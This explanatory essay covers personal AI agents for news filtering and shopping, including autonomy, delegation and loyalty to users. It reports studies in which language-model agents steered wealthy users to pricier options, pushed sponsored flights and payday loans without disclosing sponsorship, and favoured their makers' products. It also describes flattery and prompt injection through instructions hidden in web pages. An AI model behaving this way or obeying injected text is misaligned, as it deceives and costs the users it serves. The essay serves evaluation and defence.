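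According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, Maes saw two problems, which were how the agent learns when and how to help and how the user can feel comfortable delegating to it. People who write their own rules for sorting mail know what the rules do, but they have to do all the work. Experts can build the knowledge into the program instead, but then it never changes, and users may not know its limits. Maes's agents started with very little knowledge and learned by watching the user, taking her feedback and explicit instructions, and asking other people's agents. This works only for tasks that people repeat often and that different people do differently.

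One of her example agents was Newt, a news filter that Sheth built under her supervision and describes in *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering*. Newt matched keywords, used feedback to specialize in the user's interests, and explored new kinds of article with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines search profiles and keeps the more successful ones. It worked best for regular, predictable interests. A keyword filter can follow every story about the town council, but it can't act on a request for any news the reader would be sorry to have missed.

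In 1995 remarks on Elon University's site, Maes says that anyone who delegates a task, to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy, and that an agent has to earn trust over time. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier worried that agents would instead gain trust because users gradually adjusted their lives to make the agents look smart. For example, if a filter handles football well and politics badly, its owner may start to read more football, which would improve the filter's record without any improvement in the software.

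### User autonomy as a test of agents

When *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1997) appeared, people judged agents by their competence, reliability, efficiency and similar qualities. The paper added the user's autonomy to the list. *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), an earlier workshop announcement, defines autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. They illustrate it with a colleague whose new video-conferencing equipment had no off switch for the camera or the microphone. He attached an index card that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone.

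Their framework covers four features of a system. The examples in the table apply them to a news agent.

| Feature | When it undermines autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can't do what the user's goal requires | She can't exclude an outlet |
| Complexity | It can, but only with unreasonable effort | Excluding an outlet takes twelve steps |
| Knowledge of how it works | It hides something the user needs to know | She can't find out why it dropped a story |
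| Misrepresentation | The user gets false information about it | It claims to cover all local news but searches two papers |

Hidden criteria are a particular problem for agents that learn. A news filter may perform very well while its owner has no way to tell whether its rules match her goals. Some early agents explained a choice by citing a similar case where they had made the same recommendation, but they didn't reveal the rule behind it. The features can also conflict, since every control that adds capability adds complexity. Friedman and Nissenbaum also accept limits on autonomy, for instance where safety requires them.

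Later designers took up the demand for explanations. *A Personal News Agent that Talks, Learns and Explains* (Billsus and Pazzani, 1999) presents an agent for an internet-connected radio. The agent reads stories aloud and responds to spoken feedback.

### How a language-model agent filters

The agents of the 1990s could count words but not follow an argument. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a large language model as one that repeatedly observes its input, reasons about goals and constraints, plans if necessary, acts by answering or using other software, and updates its memory. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts that an agent needs for filtering: a description of the user's preferences and of relevant social values, a record of what the user has already seen, a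 way to find candidates, and a reasoning component that combines these into a ranking.

Suppose a tenant wants at most five items a day about council decisions that affect renters, with the best arguments on each side.

1. The agent stores this goal in ordinary language, so she can read it and correct it.
2. It queries newspaper sites, the council's own pages and a tenants' mailing list.
3. The language model reads the candidates and compares each with her description. A council paper called "Amendment to Schedule 4" may qualify because page 12 raises a charge that landlords can pass on.
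4. It selects five items, using the record of earlier days to avoid giving her the same dispute every morning.
5. It attaches a reason to each item, such as the passage about the charge.
6. She replies that she has read enough about parking permits. The agent amends the description, and the change applies from the next morning.

A conventional recommender learns what an item is like largely from the people who respond to it. The council paper appeared an hour ago and nobody has opened it, so there is nothing to learn from. The difference shows in the inputs to each calculation, which Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, writes out. In simplified form:

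recommender's list = R(user, time, all users' past interactions, conditions on the items)

agent's list = f(lists from several platforms, the user's goal, her own history across those platforms)

The agent thus has more information about one person than any single platform has, but much less about everyone else. This loss matters because other people's responses can reveal whether a joke is funny or a recipe works, which the text alone may not. A written description of a person's tastes also leaves out those the person hasn't noticed, like the ones Netflix and Spotify helped Ellie House discover.

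Lazar and colleagues cite one study in which plain-language preference profiles did about as well as matrix factorization, a standard way of predicting ratings from many users' behaviour. They also cite a study in which a model learned concise profiles from conversation. Matrix factorization is an old technique, so the first study doesn't show that an agent would match a large platform's current system. An agent may also depend on behavioural data indirectly, because when it searches a shop or a social network, it receives results the platform has ranked, often by clicks and purchases.

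### The argument for agents in public communication

Lazar and colleagues believe that such agents could improve what they call the digital public sphere, meaning the social, cultural and political exchange that takes place online. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Today's recommenders have four faults. They depend on mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few companies, infer what people want too narrowly from behaviour, and weaken people's control over their own attention.
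2. These faults come largely from the need to learn from the recorded behaviour of very many users.
3. A language-model agent can judge content and learn what a user wants through language, so it doesn't need those records.
4. Agents can collect material from many sites, so developers can offer them without the platforms' cooperation.
5. Reducing the four faults is worthwhile even if other problems remain.

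They conclude that technical researchers who want to improve public communication should work on these agents. They do not claim that recommenders cause polarization or abuse, because the evidence is mixed, and they accept that better recommendation may achieve little if people's own behaviour is the main cause.

The second premise explains surveillance and the concentration of power better than it explains the loss of control. A company could run a feed on a language model and still tune it to maximize viewing time. Lazar and colleagues expect that commercial incentives may push firms to do this, which is one reason they want agents that people can run outside the platforms.

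The third premise is plausible for judging content but optimistic about privacy. To serve the tenant well, an agent may need to know her rent, her debts and her health. An agent running on a company's servers would give that company a plain-language account of what she cares about, which could reveal more than her clicks do. Lazar and colleagues agree that the more accurate such a description is, the more important it is for the user to control it. In July 2025 they thought it plausible that personal devices would be able to run models as capable as the best of that time within two years.

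One objection to the fourth premise is Sun's expectation that platforms may be reluctant to open their data to outside agents. Even if platforms lost power, it could pass to whoever supplies the agents, and Lazar and colleagues concede that this might give technology companies even finer control over people's lives.

They also complain that current recommenders leave little room for social values, because users can't express a wish for a healthy democracy by clicking. An agent can take such a wish as a written instruction, but in the town that has to vote on a tax, one reader's effort would still change almost nothing. Bridging is also harder for an agent that serves one person, because the algorithm behind Community Notes needs ratings from many users. Without them, the agent could at best use a language model to estimate what both sides would approve of.

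### The costs that its advocates concede

The most obvious cost is computing. An agent that read 500 articles of 1,000 words each morning would process half a million words a day for one user. If a cheap model first read a 40-word summary of each article and a stronger model then read the best 20 in full, the total would fall to 40,000 words, or 8% of that. Lazar and colleagues propose a hierarchy of this kind and expect prices to keep falling. However, filtering by summary can discard relevant documents, and would probably discard the paper called "Amendment to Schedule 4".

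They say there is "no easy solution" to the effort that agents demand of users, and hope for interfaces that strike a balance. Most people leave ranking controls alone, so few are likely to maintain a written account of their values. Maes's agents spared users this work by watching them, but an agent that learns mainly by watching is again inferring wishes from behaviour. It could instead write each inference into the account, for example "seems to prefer short reports", where the user can delete it. This takes her less effort than writing the account herself and lets her see what the agent assumes.

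Critics also fear that an agent would trap its user in a filter bubble, showing her only what fits her existing views. Lazar and colleagues reply that people can already live in such bubbles and mostly don't, and that a user can ask her agent for variety. But they underestimate how easy an agent makes it to avoid opposing views. Today a person has to unfollow, mute and skip, while an agent needs only a one-sentence instruction. Users also won't necessarily become dissatisfied and correct the problem, since people can be pleased with a one-sided feed that misinforms them, as the experiment with feeds of three posts showed.

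A newer danger is prompt injection, in which a page contains text that the agent treats as an order. This can happen because a language model receives both its instructions and the pages it reads as text. A landlords' association could hide an instruction in its web page for any visiting agent to report that the council has postponed the vote. Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no system built on a language model was immune, and that a hijacked agent could act in the user's name while holding detailed information about her. They call the threat serious but "not clearly worse" than the present situation. That may be right for an agent that only reads and reports, since spammers and propagandists already manipulate feeds. It is much less convincing for an agent that can also send mail and spend money, because a manipulated feed can do neither. Designers can limit the damage by not giving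 those powers to the part of the system that reads untrusted pages.

The ability to explain its choices is supposed to be one of the agent's main advantages, but Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a model states don't always match how it reached its answer. If the agent tells the tenant that it left out a story for being repetitive, when the real cause was a quirk of the model, the explanation undermines her autonomy by misrepresenting the system. She can partly protect herself by changing the description and checking whether the results change as she expected.

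Agents could also leave social media with few human readers, because software would read the posts instead. Lazar and colleagues consider this a matter of design, with users deciding when to send an agent and when to take part themselves. But people who post for an audience may stop if most of that audience is software, and one reader's decision to take part wouldn't prevent that.

### "Buy a reliable laptop for work"

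Personal agents also face the problem of specifying a value. On a platform, a team of engineers turns a value into numerical weights for millions of people, whereas an agent may have only one vague sentence from its user. In Sun's example, a user asks an agent to "buy a reliable laptop for work". The agent buys the cheapest machine with decent reviews and ignores preferences she didn't mention, such as weight, appearance or brand loyalty.

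Suppose the agent finds three laptops (the figures are invented).

| Laptop | Price | Average rating | Weight | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $590 | 4.4 | 2.3 kg | 6 hours |
| B | $890 | 4.5 | 1.1 kg | 16 hours |
| C | $870 | 4.6 | 1.3 kg | 18 hours |

If the agent looks for the lowest price among laptops rated at least 4.3, it buys A. But the user works on trains and would have paid $300 more for one she could carry. The agent has also used ratings as a proxy for "reliable". If most buyers write their reviews in the first few weeks, the ratings show whether people liked a new laptop but not whether it still worked after three years.

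A more detailed instruction solves part of the problem but can rule out a product the user might prefer. If the user asks for a laptop under 1.2 kg with at least 16 hours of battery life, the agent must buy B and reject C, which is 100 grams over the limit but is cheaper, has better ratings and runs for longer. The user may have meant 1.2 kg as a rough guide. Lazar and colleagues suggest that an agent's description of its user should distinguish near-absolute constraints from softer preferences.

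People usually tell human assistants to ask when in doubt. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, proposes the same rule for language-model agents, which people can instruct to pursue a goal only at reasonable cost and to check back if unsure. The rule may not help in this case because Laptop A fits every word of the request, so nothing in the request gives the agent a reason for doubt.

Evaluation can also miss the mistake. Spotify researchers, in a paper described below, suggest measuring regret, or how much worse the agent's choice is than the available alternatives under the user's criteria. Buying A produces no regret under the stated criteria of price and rating. A high NDCG computed from clicks can mislead in the same way.

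Sun wants agents to draw out the user's missing preferences before they approach any shop, and to put them in a statement that the user can inspect and correct. The statement should be precise enough that any competent agent would carry it out correctly. One could test this by giving the same statement to two different agents. If they choose different laptops, the statement probably leaves something open. Choosing the same laptop is weaker evidence that the statement is complete, because both agents may have filled a gap with the same assumption about price.

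Too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating, so Sun asks how short the conversation can be. An agent can shorten it by asking only questions whose answers could change the purchase. If all three laptops come only in grey, asking about colour is useless, while the answer to "Will you carry it every day?" decides between A and the other two. The agent may also be able to infer some answers from the buyer's earlier purchases.

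Sun adds that many users haven't formed their preferences yet, so an interview can't uncover them. The user may realize how much weight matters to her only when she sees A next to B. A ranked list, despite its faults, lets her compare them, whereas an agent that completes the purchase for her does not.

### The delegation spectrum

In September 2026 a group at Spotify proposed a way to decide how much to leave to an agent. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, place tasks on a spectrum according to three factors:

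- **Preference specifiability** is how far the user can state what she wants in advance, as opposed to forming the preference while she looks at options.
- **Outcome verifiability** is how far software can check the result against objective criteria, such as price or delivery time.
- **Stakes and reversibility** concern how serious the consequences are and whether she can undo them.

Delegation works best when preferences are explicit, outcomes are easy to check and stakes are low. As any of these conditions weakens, the agent should move from acting alone to preparing a shortlist, and eventually to doing little more than filtering out unsuitable options. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of three tasks.

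| Task | Specifiability | Verifiability | Stakes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Prepare a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |

The last two rows don't fit the rule. The insurance plan differs from the briefing only in its higher stakes, so it should be less suitable for delegation, but Abdollahpouri and colleagues rate it more suitable. They also give the same three ratings to choosing something to watch tonight and choosing a dress for a summer wedding, but assign the film to "low" delegation and the dress to "minimal".

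Some other factor seems to influence their judgement, and Sun's paper suggests what it might be. He argues that people can't meaningfully delegate the consumption of news or entertainment, because its value lies in their own experience, whereas the value of a purchase lies in the result. Few families would miss comparing insurance plans themselves, but a person who has an agent read the news for her learns nothing unless the agent passes something on. Sun accepts that agents can still filter and schedule what people read. Summaries are an intermediate case, because the reader learns something, but from the agent's account instead of the reporter's.

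A personal agent that leaves the same subject out of its owner's news every day for a year could change how she votes, and nothing would prompt her to notice. Choosing news therefore has higher stakes than it appears to when each day's briefing is judged separately, since one poor briefing does almost no harm. A "medium" rating also understates how hard the outcome is to check. Software can confirm that an article is recent, on topic and from a named source, but it can't confirm that the agent included everything important.

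How much to delegate is therefore worth deciding separately from what the software can do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The tenant might be content to observe while an agent reorders paper, but want to collaborate on her news by reading the headlines it rejected.

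It is much harder to produce evidence on how people fare with such agents than to design the agents. Lin and colleagues counted about 30 papers on agent-based recommendation in 2024 and about 90 in 2025, and the share in which agents simulate users grew from 13% to 25%. They warn that automated scores, language-model judges and simulations are all limited in how well they capture users' experience. Sun similarly criticizes earlier research on conversational recommenders for simulating users who had fixed preferences and expressed them clearly, whereas real people change their minds or give up halfway. The small test with Letterboxd users involved real people, but they made requests to a film recommender rather than sending an agent across several services.

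A user can estimate how often her agent rejects articles she would have wanted. Suppose it rejects 495 of 500 articles each day, and she has it show her five of the rejected ones at random. After 30 days she has seen 150. If she would have wanted three of them, or 2%, the agent is probably rejecting about ten articles a day that she would have wanted. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three such articles, but reading them may show her what her description left out.

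## Whether a personal agent is loyal to its user

A personal agent is loyal if it acts in its user's interests when these conflict with those of its maker, advertisers or sellers. A user who checks a sample of the articles her agent rejected may find that it misread her description, which she could fix by writing a better one. She may also find that most of the missing articles criticize one insurer, which advertises with the agent's maker. This is a problem of loyalty, and a better description would not solve it.

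### Obedience, accuracy and flattery

Suppose a man tells his agent to renew his car insurance. The insurer sells the same policy for $200 less on a website that pays the agent's maker no commission. If the agent renews at the higher price without mentioning this, it has obeyed him but been disloyal. Waiting until he has seen the cheaper offer would be loyal, even though it doesn't strictly follow his instruction.

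*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, 2026) describes a related choice between "delegate" models, which better preserve people's autonomy, and "trustee" models, which can promote their welfare on well-understood issues but may be paternalistic or biased. Loyalty requires only that any departure from an agent's instructions be for the user's sake, and doesn't settle how far the agent should depart from them.

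An agent can be accurate without being loyal. It could describe a sponsored investment fund correctly but leave out a fund with lower fees. A loyal agent can also make mistakes, such as recommending a fund that is no longer the cheapest because its fee information is a day old.

An agent can be disloyal by flattering its user, even if it favours no advertiser. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a restaurant whose rent would take half its expected income. He may hope to hear that the plan is brilliant, and if praise keeps people subscribing, the maker profits when the agent says so, even though the man could lose his savings. A loyal agent would warn him about the rent.

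### Where the interests diverge

Sun models a purchase through an agent as an interaction between the user, the agent and the platform. The user wants to get as much as possible out of the purchase but can state only part of what she wants. The agent pursues a proxy for her goal, such as a list of conditions, and the platform pursues sales and revenue. Sun assumes that the agent works only for its user, so its objective differs from hers only through misunderstanding, as with the cheap laptop that was too heavy to carry.

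In practice, a company makes or runs the agent, and its income may depend on what the agent recommends. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, represent this with a weighted sum:

agent's objective = β · (value to the user − price / user's wealth) + γ · (basic profit + commission rate · price)

The weight β sets how much the user's interests count, and γ sets how much the company's count. Suppose two equally good flights cost $600 and $1,300, and the company earns a 10% commission on the more expensive one. Recommending the $1,300 flight earns the company $130 and costs the user an extra $700, which is 7% of the wealth of someone with $10,000 but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. With fixed weights, the agent will recommend the $1,300 flight more readily to the richer traveller, although neither traveller benefits from it.

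Wu and colleagues fitted this model to the choices of language models and found that most of them responded more consistently to the user's loss than to the commission rate. But almost all also had a general bias towards the sponsored flight that neither factor explained.

Platforms have a different conflict with the user. Sun expects that when software does the shopping, visual persuasion will matter less and platforms will instead try to infer the user's wider situation from the agent's requests. For example, if an agent requests a room with a kitchen near a cancer hospital for six weeks, the booking site can guess that the guest is probably ill, or caring for someone who is, and has little choice about where to stay.

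Sellers can also try to influence the agent directly. Abdollahpouri and colleagues compare this to search engine optimization and expect sellers to use inflated product data, hidden instructions and synthetic content written for language models. These could mislead even an agent with no commercial ties. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment that combined planted sources with an instruction to present the evidence misleadingly. Together, these reduced decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents.

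### How the main assistants earn money

The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sell subscriptions and charge developers for using their models, and some also sell advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) reports that Google brought ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its generated search summaries, in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million.

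*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found ChatGPT's ads below the answer, separate from the generated text. The paper's list of 173 advertising networks for AI products, compiled in November 2026, includes programmes for Microsoft's Copilot and for Perplexity, though some of the networks have since closed. Travel and shopping sites also run their own assistants, which recommend what the site sells.

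These sources of income create different conflicts. A commission on a flight rewards the company for recommending that flight. An ad below the answer gives the company less reason to distort the answer, but the company still gains if users have longer conversations or talk more about shopping. With subscriptions, the company gains from whatever keeps users paying, which may include flattery.

### Prices that follow the user's wealth

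One large experiment found signs of disloyalty even though nobody was paying for recommendations. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with access to personal data would steer richer users towards more expensive options. The experiment used 32 invented users, all called Alex, who covered every combination of two levels of five attributes: finances, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood. Sixteen were wealthy and sixteen were struggling financially, with the other four attributes balanced between the groups.

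Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families acted as agents in about 325,000 trials. In each trial, the agent searched a fixed catalogue and recommended five options. The catalogues held 200 flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), 200 health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month) and 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. Users made a neutral request, asked for the cheapest or the best option, or set a firm condition, such as a flight under $200. No request revealed the user's income.

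The researchers varied how much the agent could learn about Alex. Some agents had no personal data, while others had the full profile in their instructions. A third group could look up Alex's attributes one at a time, though sometimes one was blocked. The rest could open some or all of the ten emails in Alex's inbox, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same whether Alex was rich or poor, so an agent had to open "Your Annual Tax Filing" to see whether Alex had $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages.

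Nothing required the agents to read any of this. But when they could look up the whole profile, 12 of the 13 models checked the user's finances in at least 87% of trials. The smallest Qwen model did so in 30%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it picked the two about finances in 97% of trials.

The main measure was the average price of the five options recommended to wealthy users minus the average price of those recommended to struggling users. The table shows this gap for flights, averaged over the four kinds of request.

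| Personal data within reach | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | $198 | $92 | $177 |
| Profile without finances | $4 | −$1 | $17 |
| Profile without employment | $224 | $123 | $197 |
| Email subject lines only | −$2 | $0 | −$1 |
| Two emails | $248 | $149 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $59 | $41 | $91 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain where the results were reliable. Blocking the financial data nearly closed the price gap, but blocking other attributes often widened it. Blocking employment data raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. The gap was larger with two emails than with ten, perhaps because the other emails diluted the evidence of wealth.

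Personal data raised the prices of the options agents recommended to wealthy users more than it lowered them for struggling users. When agents had personal data, the flights they recommended cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for struggling users than when they had none. The insurance they recommended cost $172 more a month for wealthy users and $14 less for struggling users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

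A wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat, so an agent that recommends a more expensive flight after a neutral request isn't clearly disloyal. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, and they didn't measure whether users would have been better off. They object that information from an email about someone's pension shouldn't affect a flight search, even if it leads to a better choice.

A request for the cheapest flight is a clearer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to struggling ones, a gap of $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Many models steered users by wealth, but of the three with reported results for this request, only Gemini 2.5 Flash departed far from the explicit instruction. Agents rarely mentioned that they had passed over a cheaper option. A price limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for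 most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The experiment doesn't explain why the models behaved this way. But when a user who asked for the cheapest flight gets a more expensive one, the airline gains, whether or not it paid for that outcome. Real users will differ from these 32, who were all either clearly rich or clearly poor. Each trial was a single request, and no instruction told the agent to ignore the user's wealth. If other emails do dilute the evidence, the effect might be weaker in an inbox of thousands, unless the agent opens the tax return without reading the rest.

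### When the operator asks for favours

Wu and colleagues tested agents whose operators did have something to gain. They had 23 models act as booking assistants and suggested, without insisting, that they favour airlines that paid commission. The sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight in 64% of trials when the user's messages suggested a privileged background, and in 49% when they suggested a disadvantaged one.

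In a second test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but the models were still not loyal to the user. When they mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one requested, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

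View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* raises the objection that the models were simply following instructions, so the test doesn't show that real assistants steer people. Wu and colleagues didn't test deployed assistants, so the objection is correct about those. But a traveller can't see the operator's instructions, and the results show how little it takes to make many models act against her interests. Instructions in her favour also worked less reliably. Many models improved when told to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials.

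Maier and colleagues repeated the main tests with two OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero respectively. This defence is easy and effective, but it depends on the user thinking to ask. The assistants also had only two flights to compare, and a table can't include a flight that the operator has removed from the list.

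In another test, the operator wanted to promote payday lenders to people in financial distress. The ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies and OpenAI's models in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted every reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it was a warning. After reading 30 replies, they put the overcount below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because even if none of them was miscounted, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. At that rate, the large majority of replies would still be promoting the loans.

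An assistant may also favour its maker's products. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, when given a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's kit almost always. When told that the competitor's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models asked for advice in different fields repeatedly ranked AI-related options first. Neither result shows that a company intended the bias. A model may have seen more examples of its maker's kit in training.

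### Fiduciary duties

The law treats doctors, lawyers and trustees as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests before their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that collect personal data, and he called these companies information fiduciaries. Like patients, users reveal a lot about themselves to a more expert party that they can't monitor. The comparison suits a personal agent better than a social network, because people deliberately entrust an agent with their affairs.

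Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business dependent on targeted advertising would have trouble serving both shareholders and users. They also feared that the proposal would distract from stronger reforms, such as limits on the companies' power and business models. Their objection is strongest for agents funded by advertising.

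The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for holding agents to a fiduciary standard. It anticipates the objection that models are too opaque for anyone to guarantee their loyalty, and answers that, if so, this is a reason not to deploy them. That answer seems too hasty where payments are concerned, because a company knows who pays it even if it can't explain its model. The law could therefore forbid hidden commissions without waiting for better explanations. Such a ban would remove the conflict with advertisers, but not the steering by wealth, which arose without any payment. The fiduciary duty would have to include testing for such steering. The duty also wouldn't bind sellers who plant text for agents to read.

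### Agents that users pay for or run themselves

If users pay for an agent, its maker doesn't need advertising or commissions, though it may still be tempted to take both. Payment removes the conflict of interest only if the contract rules out advertising and commissions. Even then, the maker still has an interest in promoting its own products and flattering subscribers. Paid agents also do little for people who can't afford a subscription, who may be the most likely to need advice about a loan.

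An agent that runs on the user's own device, the kind Lazar and colleagues hope for, can keep her inbox private from the agent's maker, and no operator can add a sponsor to its instructions. But running the model there doesn't change what it learned in training. In the experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues, the two larger Qwen models ran on the researchers' own equipment and still had gaps of $138 and $141 for flights.

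A local agent also has to send requests to shops and booking sites. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research showing that agents include unnecessary personal data in such requests. The agent could instead ask for a list of every room in the city and use the user's device to pick out those near the hospital. This would take more computing, but the booking site would learn less about her illness. Sellers could still try to sway the agent with misleading descriptions.

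### Disclosure

Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 open server addresses and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. The true number is probably higher, partly because nearly 160,000 other addresses required credentials.

The ads changed with the topic and with whether the user seemed to want to buy something. Of the 6,499 ads the researchers collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit label such as "sponsored", and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. The server operators themselves had inserted at least half of the ads, so a rule that applied only to advertising networks would miss many of them.

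A labelled ad can reach the user without its label, because the model receives the label and may drop it from the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose attaching a tag to each paid item, showing the advertiser, why the item was selected and where the link leads. The agent's software would display the tag whatever the model wrote.

Disclosure makes a conflict of interest visible without removing it, and it doesn't reveal biases that nobody paid for. An operator that labels its ads could also lose sales to one that doesn't, because in experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite, agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". The effect was weaker when the instructions named a booking platform as the party the agent served.

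### Independent testing

An ordinary test of quality could easily miss disloyalty. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot prompted to serve ads in its answers lost only about 2% on some benchmarks. To detect disloyalty, testers can give an agent the same request several times and change only the user's wealth or which airline pays a commission. An agent asked for the cheapest flight should recommend the same one each time. This test works even if nobody can explain the model, and it can reveal paid bias, steering by wealth, or a preference for the maker's products.

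A test gives buyers and regulators evidence to act on, though it doesn't remove any of these conflicts. That evidence can go out of date. Maier and colleagues expected a sponsored rate of about 71% for GPT-4o from the earlier results but measured 45%, and they suspect that updates to the model explain the difference. The test can also go wrong. Their first version gave a rate of 4.7% because the model judging the replies hit its token limit before reaching a verdict. Companies could also tune an agent to pass a published test, so testers would need to keep some of their requests secret.

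Users can run a small test themselves by asking the agent for the cheapest flight once with their inbox connected and once without. Different answers don't prove disloyalty, since prices change and a model's answers vary between runs. But if the flight is more expensive every time the inbox is connected, the user has good reason to disconnect it, or at least to set a price limit in dollars.
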